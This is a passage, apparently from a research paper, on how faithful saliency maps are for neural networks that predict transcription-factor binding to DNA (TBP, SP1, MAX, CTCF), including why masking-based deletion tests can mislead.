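| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

For TBP and SP1, the networks were more confident about random DNA than about real binding sequences. They evidently did not need the motif, so a map that does not highlight it may be faithful. A simple model that only counts short words also came closest to the full networks' performance on these two proteins. MAX fits the pattern less well, because its network was almost as confident about random DNA but its maps still recovered part of the motif. All the networks scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on test data, so their test performance did not reveal that some of them were not using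 the motif.

A deletion test would not have resolved this reliably. The CTCF network still output 0.60 with every base masked, which is above the threshold for predicting binding. Masking the 32 highest-scoring positions lowered its output from 0.68 to 0.56, but masking 32 random positions lowered it to 0.40. By that test the map was worse than chance, although it had recovered more of the known motif than the map for any other protein. Han and Kim recommend checking the network's output on a fully masked sequence before computing any maps, which takes a single pass.
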